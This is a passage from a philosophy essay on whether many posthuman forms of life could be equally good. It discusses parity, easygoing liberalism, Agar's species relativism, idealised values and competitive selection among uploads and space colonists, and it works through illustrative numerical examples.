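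Valuing variety for its own sake is different because the best mix can include forms that are not the best individually, as in the example of the explorers and scholars. Valuing variety this way can also conflict with freedom of choice. If everyone freely chose to become a musician, Nozick would not object, but someone who valued variety in itself would regret it and might want some people to choose differently.

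Nozick does see uses for variety. People can enjoy in others the talents they never developed themselves, and a society of varied characters and skills may cope better when conditions change. Bostrom similarly supports letting everyone have enhancement technology, partly because people might then explore more of the posthuman realm. In all these cases variety is good because it benefits people, and a being who could get the same benefits another way would not need it.

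### Two lives and a small improvement

The small-improvement argument, which both Raz and Chang use, is meant to show that two options can fail to be ranked without being equal. Suppose one posthuman, Ada, spends ten thousand years mostly alone and comes to understand mathematics far beyond anything humans know. Another, Bela, spends ten thousand years making music with friends who can feel one another's emotions. A careful judge who knows both lives well finds neither better than the other. Now add one pleasant afternoon to Ada's life. This makes her life better than it was, so if the two original lives were exactly equal, her improved life would also have to be better than Bela's. But it seems absurd that one afternoon in ten thousand years should decide between them. If it doesn't, the original lives were not equal.

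Let *A* and *B* be the two lives, and let *A*⁺ be the improved version of *A*. If *A* = *B* and *A*⁺ > *A*, then *A*⁺ > *B*. The judge accepts that *A*⁺ > *A* but denies that *A*⁺ > *B*, so the judge must also deny that *A* = *B*.

This helps to answer the objection that exact ties are improbable. Suppose we score each life for understanding and companionship. Ada gets 9 and 3, and Bela gets 3 and 9. If understanding has weight *w* and companionship 1 − *w*, Ada's total is 3 + 6*w* and Bela's is 9 − 6*w*. Suppose also that there is no single correct weight, that any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, and that one life is better than another only if it scores higher on every reasonable weight. Ada's total rises from 5.4 to 6.6 as *w* increases, while Bela's falls from 6.6 to 5.4, so neither life is better. Raising Ada's understanding to 9.1 would not make her life better than Bela's, because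 at *w* = 0.4 she would still have only 5.44 to Bela's 6.6.

If 0.5 were the only correct weight, the two lives would tie only if Ada's score for understanding were exactly 9, which would be an unlikely coincidence. With the range of weights, neither life is better for any score from 7 to 12, so the lack of a ranking is quite ordinary.

The many-good view also requires that no single design has everything, because a life with 12 for understanding and 12 for companionship would beat both Ada's and Bela's on every weight. If the reasonable weights ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, one life would be better than the other unless Ada's score was between about 8.8 and 9.2. The wider the range of reasonable weights, the more forms can share the top, but nobody has a way to measure how wide that range is.

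One objection is that Bela's life may be slightly better or worse than Ada's, and the judge cannot tell which. The extra afternoon would then leave the verdict unchanged because the judge's uncertainty is much larger than the value of an afternoon. Chang replies with cases where ignorance seems unlikely. I may find that neither coffee nor tea tastes better to me, and making the tea slightly more fragrant may not change that, even though I am the authority on how they taste to me. This reply works less well for posthumans, since nobody has lived either life.

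John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On his view, it could be neither true nor false that Ada's life is better than Bela's. This would undermine parity as a distinct relation. But it would make little difference to a being choosing between the two lives, because neither choice would clearly be a mistake.

Beings who can change form repeatedly face a more practical problem. Suppose someone gives up Ada's improved life for Bela's, since neither is better, and later gives up Bela's life for Ada's original one for the same reason. Each change seemed permissible, but they end up with a worse life than the one they started with. They could avoid this by never taking a form worse than one they have already given up, but they would have to remember their earlier forms and still be able to judge them fairly.

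### Easygoing liberalism

Forethought describes a version of this outlook for the future as a whole, which it calls "easygoing liberalism". On this view, people should get to live the lives they want, and it doesn't much matter which lives those are. Material abundance and individual freedom would then be basically enough for a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

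Forethought describes a future that people who hold this view could aim for, called common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Most of us would be delighted to hear that our descendants would live like this.

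Forethought thinks this future could still contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. They might allow people to own digital minds, or ban some of the best experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. To show how much one flaw could matter, Forethought supposes that the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. A world of happy, free clones would then do badly, as would a world of very diverse but mindlessly contented drones.

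In the simplest version, a future's value is the product of *N* independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the expected value of the product is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. In that case, a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is about 7% of the roughly 0.48 scored by one in the top thousandth.

The model treats the factors as independent, which makes its conclusion look more secure than it is. A society wise enough to protect autonomy might also be better at noticing that it had wronged its digital minds. Most of the flaws that Forethought mentions also have little to do with which forms people choose. Slavery would ruin a future whether it contained one form or many, so someone can accept that a great future is fragile and still think that many forms are equally good.

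### When value has a ceiling

Common-sense utopia also faces an objection about scale. On the linear views described earlier, a civilisation in one solar system achieves almost none of the possible value. An easygoing liberal therefore needs a bounded view, on which value has a ceiling however many resources are available. A good reason to want a bounded view is that linear views have an implication many people would call fanatical. Forethought notes that, on a linear view, it would be better to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise.

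An easygoing liberal must put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, rather than on the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so with a ceiling on the total, the view becomes linear again in practice. The ceiling must also be low enough for a single solar system to get most of the way to it. Forethought objects that views that cap the difference humanity makes can prefer one gamble to another that is at least as likely to reach every level of overall value, and more likely to reach some.

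Even a low ceiling is not enough, because a view also needs a rule for how bad things count against good ones. Suppose we measure both in star systems' worth, and an amount *x* of good has value *x*/(1 + *x*). One star system of good then has value 0.5, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great, and no amount of good can be worth more than 1. Suppose also that an amount *x* of bad has value −*x*/(1 + *x*).

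Suppose humanity has settled all 10²² stars in the part of the universe it can affect, and one part in 10²² of what it makes there, or one star system's worth, is bad. If the view scores goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads are worth −0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so this almost perfect civilisation is not mostly great. If the view subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, the total is almost exactly 1.

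So a view is easygoing only if it has a low ceiling and nets goods against bads. Forethought thinks that scoring them separately is more natural, and that netting has strange results. On the netting view, a future with a million galaxies of terrible lives, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of good ones, is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that whole future mostly great. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the netting view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of an extremely bad future could outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. Forethought concludes that easygoing views are probably wrong.

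These are strong objections to easygoing liberalism, but weaker ones against the many-good view. In the example, one star system of bad things spoils the civilisation, whether the other stars hold one form or a million. A person could refuse to accept even that much suffering and still have no preference among the many forms that never suffer.

Anyone who accepts parity also rejects Forethought's assumption that all futures can be ranked. Without that assumption, a single number may not be able to represent the value of each future, and there may be no such thing as 90% of the value of the best one. A defender of parity could aim instead for any future that no feasible alternative would improve on. Futures of many kinds might pass that test, and beings would be free to choose among the best forms. Common-sense utopia might still fail the test, because a larger and happier future could be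 better on every reasonable weighting.

### Preference and goodness

Jackson (2008), in *The Amorality of Preference*, supports enhancement but criticises libertarians who treat personal choice as beyond question. He argues that people prefer things because they already value them on other grounds, so preferring something does not make it valuable. The strength of a preference is therefore weak evidence of whether satisfying it would make someone's life go better.

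Jackson's examples come from choosing children's traits. He thinks that parents may choose a child's sex, because neither sex is better and the child has no interest at stake. But he thinks it wrong for deaf parents to select an embryo for deafness. He argues that hearing is worth having and that a child who can hear can also learn sign language. Many deaf people would dispute his view of deafness, but he is right that if everything someone might choose counted as good, no one could choose badly.

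The many-good view can accept this. On Raz's picture, reasons first rule out the inferior options, and people then choose among the rest by preference, so preference does not have to create any value. Jackson himself allows for both steps. He treats purple skin as a matter of taste, but thinks it at least arguable that more intelligence or better health makes a life better. The remaining dispute is over how many very different forms would survive the first step.

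The objection is stronger against Nozick's model, in which a utopia is a world that its own members judge to be the best. Bader notes that this judgement covers only institutions, so a world could pass the test and be miserable in other ways. Philosophical Disquisitions reports three replies that Bader makes on Nozick's behalf. First, a test based on people's own standards adds something new to the debate about utopia, whereas an objective test would just repeat old disputes about value. Second, the people an objective standard applies to should ideally be able to endorse it. Third, earlier utopians were often disastrously wrong, so we should be humble about any standard we think is objective. The second reply is the most relevant to redesigned minds, but it would need the ban on manufactured wants, since an engineer could otherwise design beings to endorse any standard.

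### Would many forms survive?

Suppose many forms are equally good and everyone is free to choose among them. Wolff argues in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* that a framework open to every kind of community would end up favouring one kind. If a community shares its wealth, its rich members can leave with their property, while poor people from elsewhere ask to join. To survive, the community has to restrict both, and the restrictions may destroy the spirit that attracted people to it. Communities also need land, and outsiders can tempt members to sell it.

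Some changes are hard to reverse. Wolff imagines a group of farmers who sell up to become corporate raiders and later find that land has become too expensive for them to go back. He expects a few communities to find a niche and the rest to drift towards something like nineteenth-century capitalism. This can happen even if nobody wants it, just as city centres have come to contain much the same shops although many people regret it.

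According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick never responded to the extensive criticism of his book, but the book gives his defenders some material. He allows a community to own its land jointly, which could prevent members from selling it piece by piece. New members can sign contracts that entitle them to compensation if the community changes its character. He also notes that people can return to a way of life they once rejected, because they keep records of it, whereas evolution cannot easily bring back a lost mutation. Wolff's farmers show that records are not always enough, since they remember how to farm but cannot afford the land.

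Jackson makes the opposite prediction. He compares the future to online shops, which can stock huge numbers of books and songs that few people want because shelf space doesn't limit them. If scarcity ends, he expects bodies to become as varied as tastes, and he is more worried that posthumans will split into groups that cannot understand one another. But his forecast assumes abundance, while Wolff's depends on competition for land. Posthumans would still need energy and matter, and if these remained scarce, a form that earned little might disappear however good it was to have.

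Even if Wolff's prediction is right, the surviving communities might not be the best ones. Bader points out that people may stay in a community they consider second best because moving costs too much or because somebody forces them to. Everyone could likewise end up with a form they consider second best. Someone who accepted both the many-good view and Wolff's prediction would therefore have a reason to want more than a minimal state. Such a state could, for instance, guarantee each form enough energy and living space to survive without outbidding the others.

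## The view that the best form depends on the starting point

The comparison between Ada the mathematician and Bela the musician assumed that one careful judge could assess both lives. If the starting-point view is right, there may be no neutral judge. Bostrom's remark that Joe Bloggs might not gain by turning into Haydn lends this view some support.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar judges what is best for a being by its species, and concludes that humans should stay roughly as they are. Bostrom, drawing on David Lewis, judges it by what an individual would value after ideal reflection, and concludes that humans should explore other forms. So accepting that the best form depends on the starting point doesn't settle how far humans should change.

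### Agar on what is good for humans

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now achieve. In *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), a summary of his book *Humanity's End*, he rejects radical enhancement, which improves abilities far beyond those levels. His benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. Genetic changes that made someone as fast as an elite athlete today would be moderate, but changes that let someone sprint like a cheetah would be radical.

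His argument in that book relies on species relativism, the idea that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He thinks radical enhancement would probably create beings outside the human species. These beings might do very well by their own standards and still have less of what humans value.

*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, fills in the missing steps in Agar's case against radical enhancement. Agar argues that humans should promote or honour their own values, and that radical enhancement may create beings whose lives lack value by those standards, so humans should not pursue it. He uses the precautionary principle to get from what may happen to what we should do. Roughly, this principle rules out any policy that has even a small chance of a particularly bad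 outcome. According to the post, anyone who uses the principle has to specify how bad the outcome must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution to take, and different choices give very different advice.

In his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar explains in more detail what humans would lose. He contrasts two ways of valuing an enhancement. On the objective ideal, more of a capacity never makes a life worse, although each addition may help less than the one before. On the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards, more of a capacity can make a life worse. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), also from Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a person who would gain from an extra 100 IQ points but lose from an extra 500.

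Capacities bring two kinds of good. Chess can bring prize money, which is an external good because someone could get it in other ways. It can also bring the pleasure of planning an attack, which is internal to the game. *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (McBain, 2014) reports Agar's view that internal goods grow with a capacity up to a point and then decline. Part of his explanation is that we understand other people's experiences by simulating them. Anyone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what it is like to be the footballer Lionel Messi, but nobody could imagine being a robotic super-Messi, so we would value that player's experiences less.

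Agar gives no formula, but a made-up one helps to test the argument. Let *x* be a capacity as a multiple of the normal human level. Suppose its external goods are worth *x*, and its internal goods are worth 6*x* − *x*² up to *x* = 6 and nothing beyond that. A normal human then scores 6. The total peaks at 12.25, when *x* is 3.5, and falls back to 6 when *x* is 6. It then rises again with the external goods, so a being with thirteen times the normal capacity scores 13, which is more than the best moderately enhanced human.

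Agar's conclusion therefore requires both that internal goods decline and that external goods either level off or be available without radical enhancement. Their being available without it is often plausible, since someone who wants to cross a continent quickly can take a train instead of acquiring faster legs. It is less plausible for a goal such as understanding physics that no human brain could grasp.

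A transhumanist might add that enhanced players could invent harder games with internal goods of their own. Agar can reply that these would be goods for the new players, and that present humans have no reason to give up their own goods for them. He also doubts that the original person would survive radical enhancement, because enhanced people might find their earlier lives so dull that they stopped remembering or caring about them.

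### Does the species matter?

Falao (*From Humanity to Posthumanity*, 2016) objects that Agar's reasoning is circular, because being human does not by itself oblige anyone to stay human. Falao adds that nobody has clearly defined what being human involves. Someone full of cybernetic implants might still have an ordinary human genome.

Agar takes his definition of a species from biology. It is a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create such a barrier. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts both that the barrier would arise and that it would matter. People who never aged might prefer to marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate breeding population. Agar's main worries about very long lives are that people would fear death more, care less about those they now love,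 and lose their identities. All of this could happen to people who still had children with unenhanced partners.

In his more serious objection, Blackford grants that human standards are the right ones. Humans share a few values, such as security and love of kin, but otherwise disagree widely about what matters. The shared values may even include a wish to escape human limits. If so, a human could have good reason, by human standards, to become something else. Agar accepts that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but fears that they would sacrifice other human values in pursuing them. How much such a sacrifice matters seems to vary from person to person, so it is natural to look for the standard in the individual instead of the species.

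### Values a person may already have

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He says the definition leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. If "we" means humanity, the theory resembles Agar's. Bostrom applies it to individuals. On his version, something is a value for a person if and only if that person would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking clearly.

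A person can therefore be wrong about their own values. Agar's example is a music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor. If they would love the Mass once they knew it, it may already be among their musical values. Bostrom thinks some posthuman goods are like this. If he is right, we can put human interests first and still support becoming posthuman, because some human ideals may be out of reach for anyone with a human brain and body.

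This shows only that posthuman goods could be among our values. Whether they are depends on what P* would want, which nobody knows. Agar also objects that idealising can remove values as well as add them. His example is a posthuman with a very keen nose who takes refined pleasure in the smell of dog excrement. It seems absurd to say that present humans already value this smell, or that parents should give their children a taste for it.

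A defender could accept the smell as a harmless new pleasure, since adults enjoy many things that disgusted them as children. Losing a value is harder to accept. Suppose perfect acquaintance with posthuman friendship would make a father's love for his slow, forgetful children seem hardly worth having. Few fathers would conclude that this love had never been among their values.

### When a change alters the standard

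Enhancement can change the standards by which people later judge it, which is a problem for both Agar and Bostrom. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes how they evaluate the experience. She asks which preferences someone facing such a choice should follow: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?" Agar gives the extreme example of the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb people into a collective mind. The victims may be unable to see afterwards that anything went wrong. Agar calls such changes rationally irreversible.

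Not every enhancement raises this difficulty, because Paul's question arises only when a person's old and new standards disagree. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring. If he was right, people who stopped ageing would regret it by both standards.

People who change in small steps can check each step before they take it, so this may seem safer. But suppose Mira has 10 units of understanding and 10 of companionship, and gives them equal weight. A clinic offers her three operations. Each adds 2 units of understanding, but they take away 1, 2 and 4 units of companionship respectively. After each operation, the weight she gives understanding rises by 0.1 and the weight she gives companionship falls by 0.1.

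| Operations so far | Understanding | Companionship | Weight of understanding | Value by her new standard | Value by her original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 12 | 9 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Two | 14 | 7 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| Three | 16 | 3 | 0.8 | 13.4 | 9.5 |

Mira judges each operation by the weights she has just before it, and she approves all three because she expects gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Another clinic offers the mirror image, three operations that increase companionship and reduce understanding. Mira would approve all of those too and end up with 3 units of understanding and 16 of companionship.

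Mira the scholar rates her own life at 13.4, her original life at 10 and the companion's life at 5.6. Mira the companion rates her own life at 13.4 and the scholar's at 5.6. Neither would swap with the other or return to her original life. But the original Mira would rate both lives at 9.5, which is worse than having no operation. Which of the two she becomes could depend on which clinic had a free appointment.

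The example bears on a popular reply to Agar, that radical enhancement could happen gradually. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching it through a long series of moderate enhancements over generations. To spare any individual a drastic change, Brennan would give some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, and limit later ones to a moderate improvement on the person's own baseline. Falao likewise thinks that Agar could accept gradual change over generations. Brennan's plan could well keep people from feeling alienated from their earlier selves. But the first generation might still reject the final result, even if each generation approved its own small step, as Mira did.

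Agar's rule, as Brennan reports it, is to judge radical enhancement from one's current evaluative framework. Mira could follow it by writing down her original weights and refusing the third operation. This would protect what she cares about now, but also stop her from discovering that she gave understanding too little weight.

Blackford replies that current values usually include some openness to change. People have children, train as doctors or join the army knowing this will change what they care about, and most children want to grow up. Societies have changed their values too. If our ancestors had foreseen the decline of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented it, and most of us are glad they didn't.

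But no one has yet become posthuman, so people can't observe posthuman life in the way that someone who wants to become a doctor can watch doctors at work. Blackford borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard and calls radical enhancement an adventure, like a young person's open-ended trip to find herself, rather than an aspiration to a known role. Blackford therefore recommends moderate enhancement first, with pauses to assess the changes. These pauses would help Mira only if she judged the changes by her earlier standards as well as her current ones.

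### Which idealised self?

A follower of Lewis has another answer to Mira's problem, which is that the right standard is the one she would have after ideal reflection, not the one she starts or ends with. That would settle the matter if ideal reflection gave a single result, but Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that it may not, even for one person.

The usual requirement is full information, but no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of his present self with a brain the size of a galaxy. The descendant's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in complex patterns. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious that Carlsmith would be wrong to miss, or its values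 may have drifted until they have nothing to do with his. Carlsmith doubts that anything determines which of these is true.

The order in which someone learns things may also matter. If Mira vividly imagined the scholar's life first, her weights might shift before she came to the companion's life, just as they did after surgery. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. An altruist who might call the book brainwashing beforehand would call it an insight after reading it.

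Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. We could look for one that is correct whatever the person thinks. But full information doesn't determine how to weigh one basic value against another, and extra requirements, such as empathy or calm, need a justification of their own. We could instead use the procedure the person now favours, but people are often torn about this and can be mistaken. Or we could use the procedure the person would favour after idealisation, which is circular. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the procedure would exclude very little, because successful brainwashing would pass.

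The best reply is that reflection may still rule out a great deal. Perhaps none of Mira's plausible idealised selves would want to spend her life eating bricks, even if some favour the scholar and others the companion. Carlsmith accepts this and allows that the different procedures may agree. If they don't, the starting-point view leads to a version of the many-good view for each person. Some forms would be mistakes for Mira, and no fact about her would rank the rest. Carlsmith thinks people in this position have to create their values partly by choosing. Someone who learned that their idealised self would be a monster could refuse to follow it.

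Lewis's theory faces a separate problem if different people's idealised selves disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this problem as a recurring one for theories of this type. But Mira's case shows that one person's reflection might be enough to produce disagreement.

### A being content with very little

Like desire theories, the starting-point view seems to set too low a standard for what is good for easily satisfied minds. Suppose an engineer builds a mind called Tam that wants only to keep one small room tidy. Tam has the room, enjoys the work and would want nothing else however long it reflected. On Lewis's theory, Tam already has everything that is a value for Tam. If the engineer made a whole species of such minds, Agar's relativism would seem to imply that tidying is what is good for them.

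Tam might want more after getting to know music or friendship, as the music lover would want the Mass. But the engineer could design Tam's wants so that no such experience would change them. Agar could reply that his relativism concerns what members of a species *properly* value. If this means more than what they would value on reflection, he needs a standard from outside the species, and his view is no longer fully relative.

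A better defence is to separate Tam's welfare from the decision to create Tam. The engineer also has a starting point, and may value understanding and love enough to have good reason to build a richer mind instead, even if Tam would not be badly off. This defence also explains why it would be wrong to turn an existing person into Tam. Mira, for example, would lose nearly everything that matters by her current standards, however content she was afterwards.

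This reply makes the view more believable but limits its use. The view can guide beings that already exist, but designers choose the starting points of new minds, so only the designers' values can guide that choice. Brennan's plan has the same limit, because a child enhanced before birth has no earlier standards to consult.

### Can an unknown good be a reason?

Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that appeals to posthuman value fail altogether. To endorse a posthuman future for good reasons, we must be able to understand those reasons. Someone who has never kite-surfed can still agree to try it because it sounds like fun and they enjoy taking risks. Bostrom, drawing on Lewis, instead asks us to count as our own some values that we cannot yet comprehend, and Vaccari replies that something unknown cannot be a reason.

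Vaccari also thinks nobody can work out what a posthuman future would contain, because it would result from countless separate choices by people with different values. Greater capacities don't reliably bring benefit either. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, who has great empathy and uses it to swindle pensioners. And even if there is a large space of possible forms, as Bostrom suggests, it doesn't follow that the forms outside the human region are better, since different creatures may live in separate worlds of experience, none wider or better than the others. Vaccari concludes that posthumanity has no place in the moral philosophy of enhancement.

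The claim that an unknown cannot be a reason is too strong. The tribe in Bostrom's valley has some reason to explore the land beyond the ridge, although nobody knows what is there. That is a reason to send scouts, but a much weaker reason for the whole tribe to move. Vaccari's argument also counts against opponents of enhancement, as Vaccari points out. If we cannot tell what posthuman lives would be like, Agar cannot be confident that they would be worse for us.

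People can justify many enhancements without appealing to posthuman values. Blackford notes that people function near their peak for only about two decades and then decline, and that someone who dislikes this already has a reason to want to slow ageing. Such reasons can support a first step, and perhaps several more, but they cannot show which distant posthuman form would be best.

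## The view that competition will decide the form

Mira can protect what she cares about by refusing the third operation. But suppose people who accept it earn more than she does, and anyone who earns enough can make copies of themselves. Before long, almost everybody might descend from someone who had all three operations, even though Mira never changed her mind and nobody forced her to. On the selection view, the forms that gain resources and reproduce fastest will spread in the same way, whether they are good or bad.

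Optimists might welcome this, because selection has already turned single cells into creatures with minds, science and music. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls this attitude Panglossian and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, our past may have been lucky. Even if life died out before producing intelligence on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to look back at their own planet's history would see a success. Second, even if past progress was inevitable, it could end. He concludes that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will go well, though he doesn't predict that it will go badly.

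### Minds that copy and trim themselves

Bostrom's argument begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would not need to grow up, so a population of uploads might double within days. The economy could not grow that fast, so income per head would fall until most uploads earned barely enough to keep running.

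Settling space would only delay the point at which population outgrows its resources. If a sphere of settlement grows from 100 to 200 light years in radius, which takes at least a century, its resources rise eightfold. A population that doubled every year over the same century would multiply by about 10³⁰. Humans have avoided this trap for the past two hundred years because they reproduce slowly and few of them want as many children as possible. Bostrom points out that a man with that goal would spend his time donating to sperm banks.

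In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive workers again and again, so that most uploads descend from perhaps a thousand humans or fewer and earn little more than they need to survive. On this account, the population becomes much more uniform before anybody has edited a mind.

In the next stage, uploads edit their own minds. When income is close to subsistence, keeping an ability that costs more than it earns threatens an upload's survival. An upload might stop doing arithmetic and buy it from a specialist firm, then do the same with language, and finally pay for a module to run its personal life. Modules that fit a common standard would work with more partners and earn more. Uploads who insisted on doing everything themselves would be less efficient and would lose out over time. The result could be an economy of enormous intelligence and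 wealth in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits.

Bostrom also describes a milder outcome, in which the workers stay conscious but give up everything they once did for its own sake, such as love, games, art and philosophy. They spend their lives in drudgery, improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Both outcomes depend on facts nobody knows. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind, if a module for mathematics works well only with the language module it developed alongside. Consciousness might also be hard to remove. Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, suggests that any mind that can represent itself and the world may be conscious. In that case even the most ruthless competitors would be conscious, though their experiences might not be pleasant.

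Play might also survive because it advertises a good mind. Human jokes and poems may have spread partly for this reason, much as a peacock's tail advertises health because only a healthy bird can carry it. Bostrom doubts that this would protect play among uploads. They need not attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their minds directly, just as lenders today would rather see a bank statement than a Rolex. Some displays also have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

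A group can lose the competition and still survive. Suppose that hobbyists, who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy, and drudges, who reinvest everything, each start with half of all wealth. The hobbyists' wealth grows by 1% a year and the drudges' by 2%. After a thousand years the hobbyists are about 21,000 times richer than when they started, but they own only about one part in 19,000 of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the drudges use up resources that could have supported far more good lives. He also doubts that such powerful neighbours would respect the hobbyists' property for ever. Someone who wanted only for some good lives to continue could accept the outcome if the property rights held.

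### A race across space

Settlers of other stars might face a similar pressure. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds", craft that found new colonies. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps the resources. He also assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony can act on its own wishes, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to take effect. The colonists at the front will then be those whose ancestors advanced fastest.

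Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, so each colony has *N*/*A* successors on average. If *N*/*A* were above 1 at the front, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther. They would leave fewer successors but pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *N*/*A* falls to 1. A colony at the front that launches a thousand seeds therefore loses 999 of them on average.

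In this model the colonists also behave alike. All seeds launched from the same region at the same time have the same speed and toughness and head for the same destination, even if oases differ. But the model partly assumes this likeness, since Hanson gives every colony the same preferences and technology. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of building civilisations that last. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

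Selection needs many generations to have this effect. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel in short hops. A civilisation that sent its probes directly to distant galaxies would need only a few generations, so selection would have much less opportunity to change its descendants. Hanson also allows that slower waves of colonists might follow the first and live on resources that grow too slowly to be worth the first wave's while. Even this race could therefore leave room for more than one kind of colonist. A second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume of space, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49.

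### Upgrades that pay only until others have them

Competition can work against everybody's interests even if no one uploads. For example, two lawyers, Ana and Ben, might each be considering a memory implant. The implant costs 3 units and is in itself worth 1 to its owner. If only one of them has it, that lawyer also takes clients worth 5 from the other. In the table, Ana's result comes first in each pair.

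| | Ben declines | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana declines** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **Ana gets the implant** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Ana is 3 units better off with the implant whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So both get it, and both end up 2 units worse off than if neither had. In general, let *b* be the benefit of an enhancement in itself, *c* the loss from getting it, and *p* the advantage of being the only one to have it. The trap exists when *c* is more than *b* but less than *b* + *p*. An enhancement that prevented a serious disease would probably not create the trap, because *b* alone would exceed *c*.

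Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that even enhancements with large benefits of their own can leave people worse off when those enhancements become obsolete. He supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics. People could replace an old exoskeleton, but not genes edited when they were embryos, and perhaps not an implant their brains learned to use in infancy. Most people now spend twenty or thirty years near the peak of their abilities relative to others, but rapid progress might shrink that to two or three years in their early twenties.

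In an example with invented numbers, an enhancement lasts for 60 years of adult life and gives its owner a net benefit of 0.5 points a year, apart from any competitive effects. The owner also gains 4 points a year for the first 3 years, while ahead of everyone else, and loses 1 point a year for the other 57, when younger people are ahead. The total is 30 + 12 − 57 = −15. Someone who declined the enhancement would be behind everybody for all 60 years, losing 2 points a year, for a total of −120. Each generation therefore chooses to be enhanced, although each would be better off, with a total of 0, if nobody were enhanced.

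Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to want a ban on some enhancements that people cannot update. Governments could refuse to fund the research or forbid surgeons to provide the enhancements. He accepts that the case for a ban disappears if progress is slow enough for people to stay competitive for three or four decades. The case also weakens if the brilliance of the young makes everyone richer. In the example, an indirect benefit of 0.3 a year would add 18 over a lifetime and turn the loss of 15 into a gain of 3. Sparrow thinks that envy and regret would often outweigh such gains, but his only evidence comes from today's rich societies, where higher average incomes don't seem to have made people correspondingly happier.

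A race like this would not settle on one form. Members of the newest generation might be very similar to one another, but each older generation would live on beside them with different capacities that it could not exchange.

### Agreeing to stop

Ana and Ben would both gain from an agreement that neither could break. Bostrom considers equivalents for a whole society. Banning outsourcing would be expensive, because it is often the most efficient way to get work done. He prefers to tax it and use the money to subsidise minds that keep their own abilities and pleasures. People who valued such minds could pay for them voluntarily, but each donor's contribution would make almost no difference, so everybody might leave it to someone else.

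Preventing accidental mutations in uploads would probably not stop ruthless competitors from appearing. Uploads could prevent almost all such mutations by checking each copy against the original, but minds also change by learning, adding abilities and influencing one another. Bostrom also notes that some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

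Taxes and subsidies would work only if nobody outside the society could take advantage of them. A country that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom therefore concludes that evolution could be controlled only by a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that enforced itself. It could also contain a great variety of posthuman forms. He admits that creating one might increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. Hanson (2008) likewise thinks that the mix of personalities among space colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

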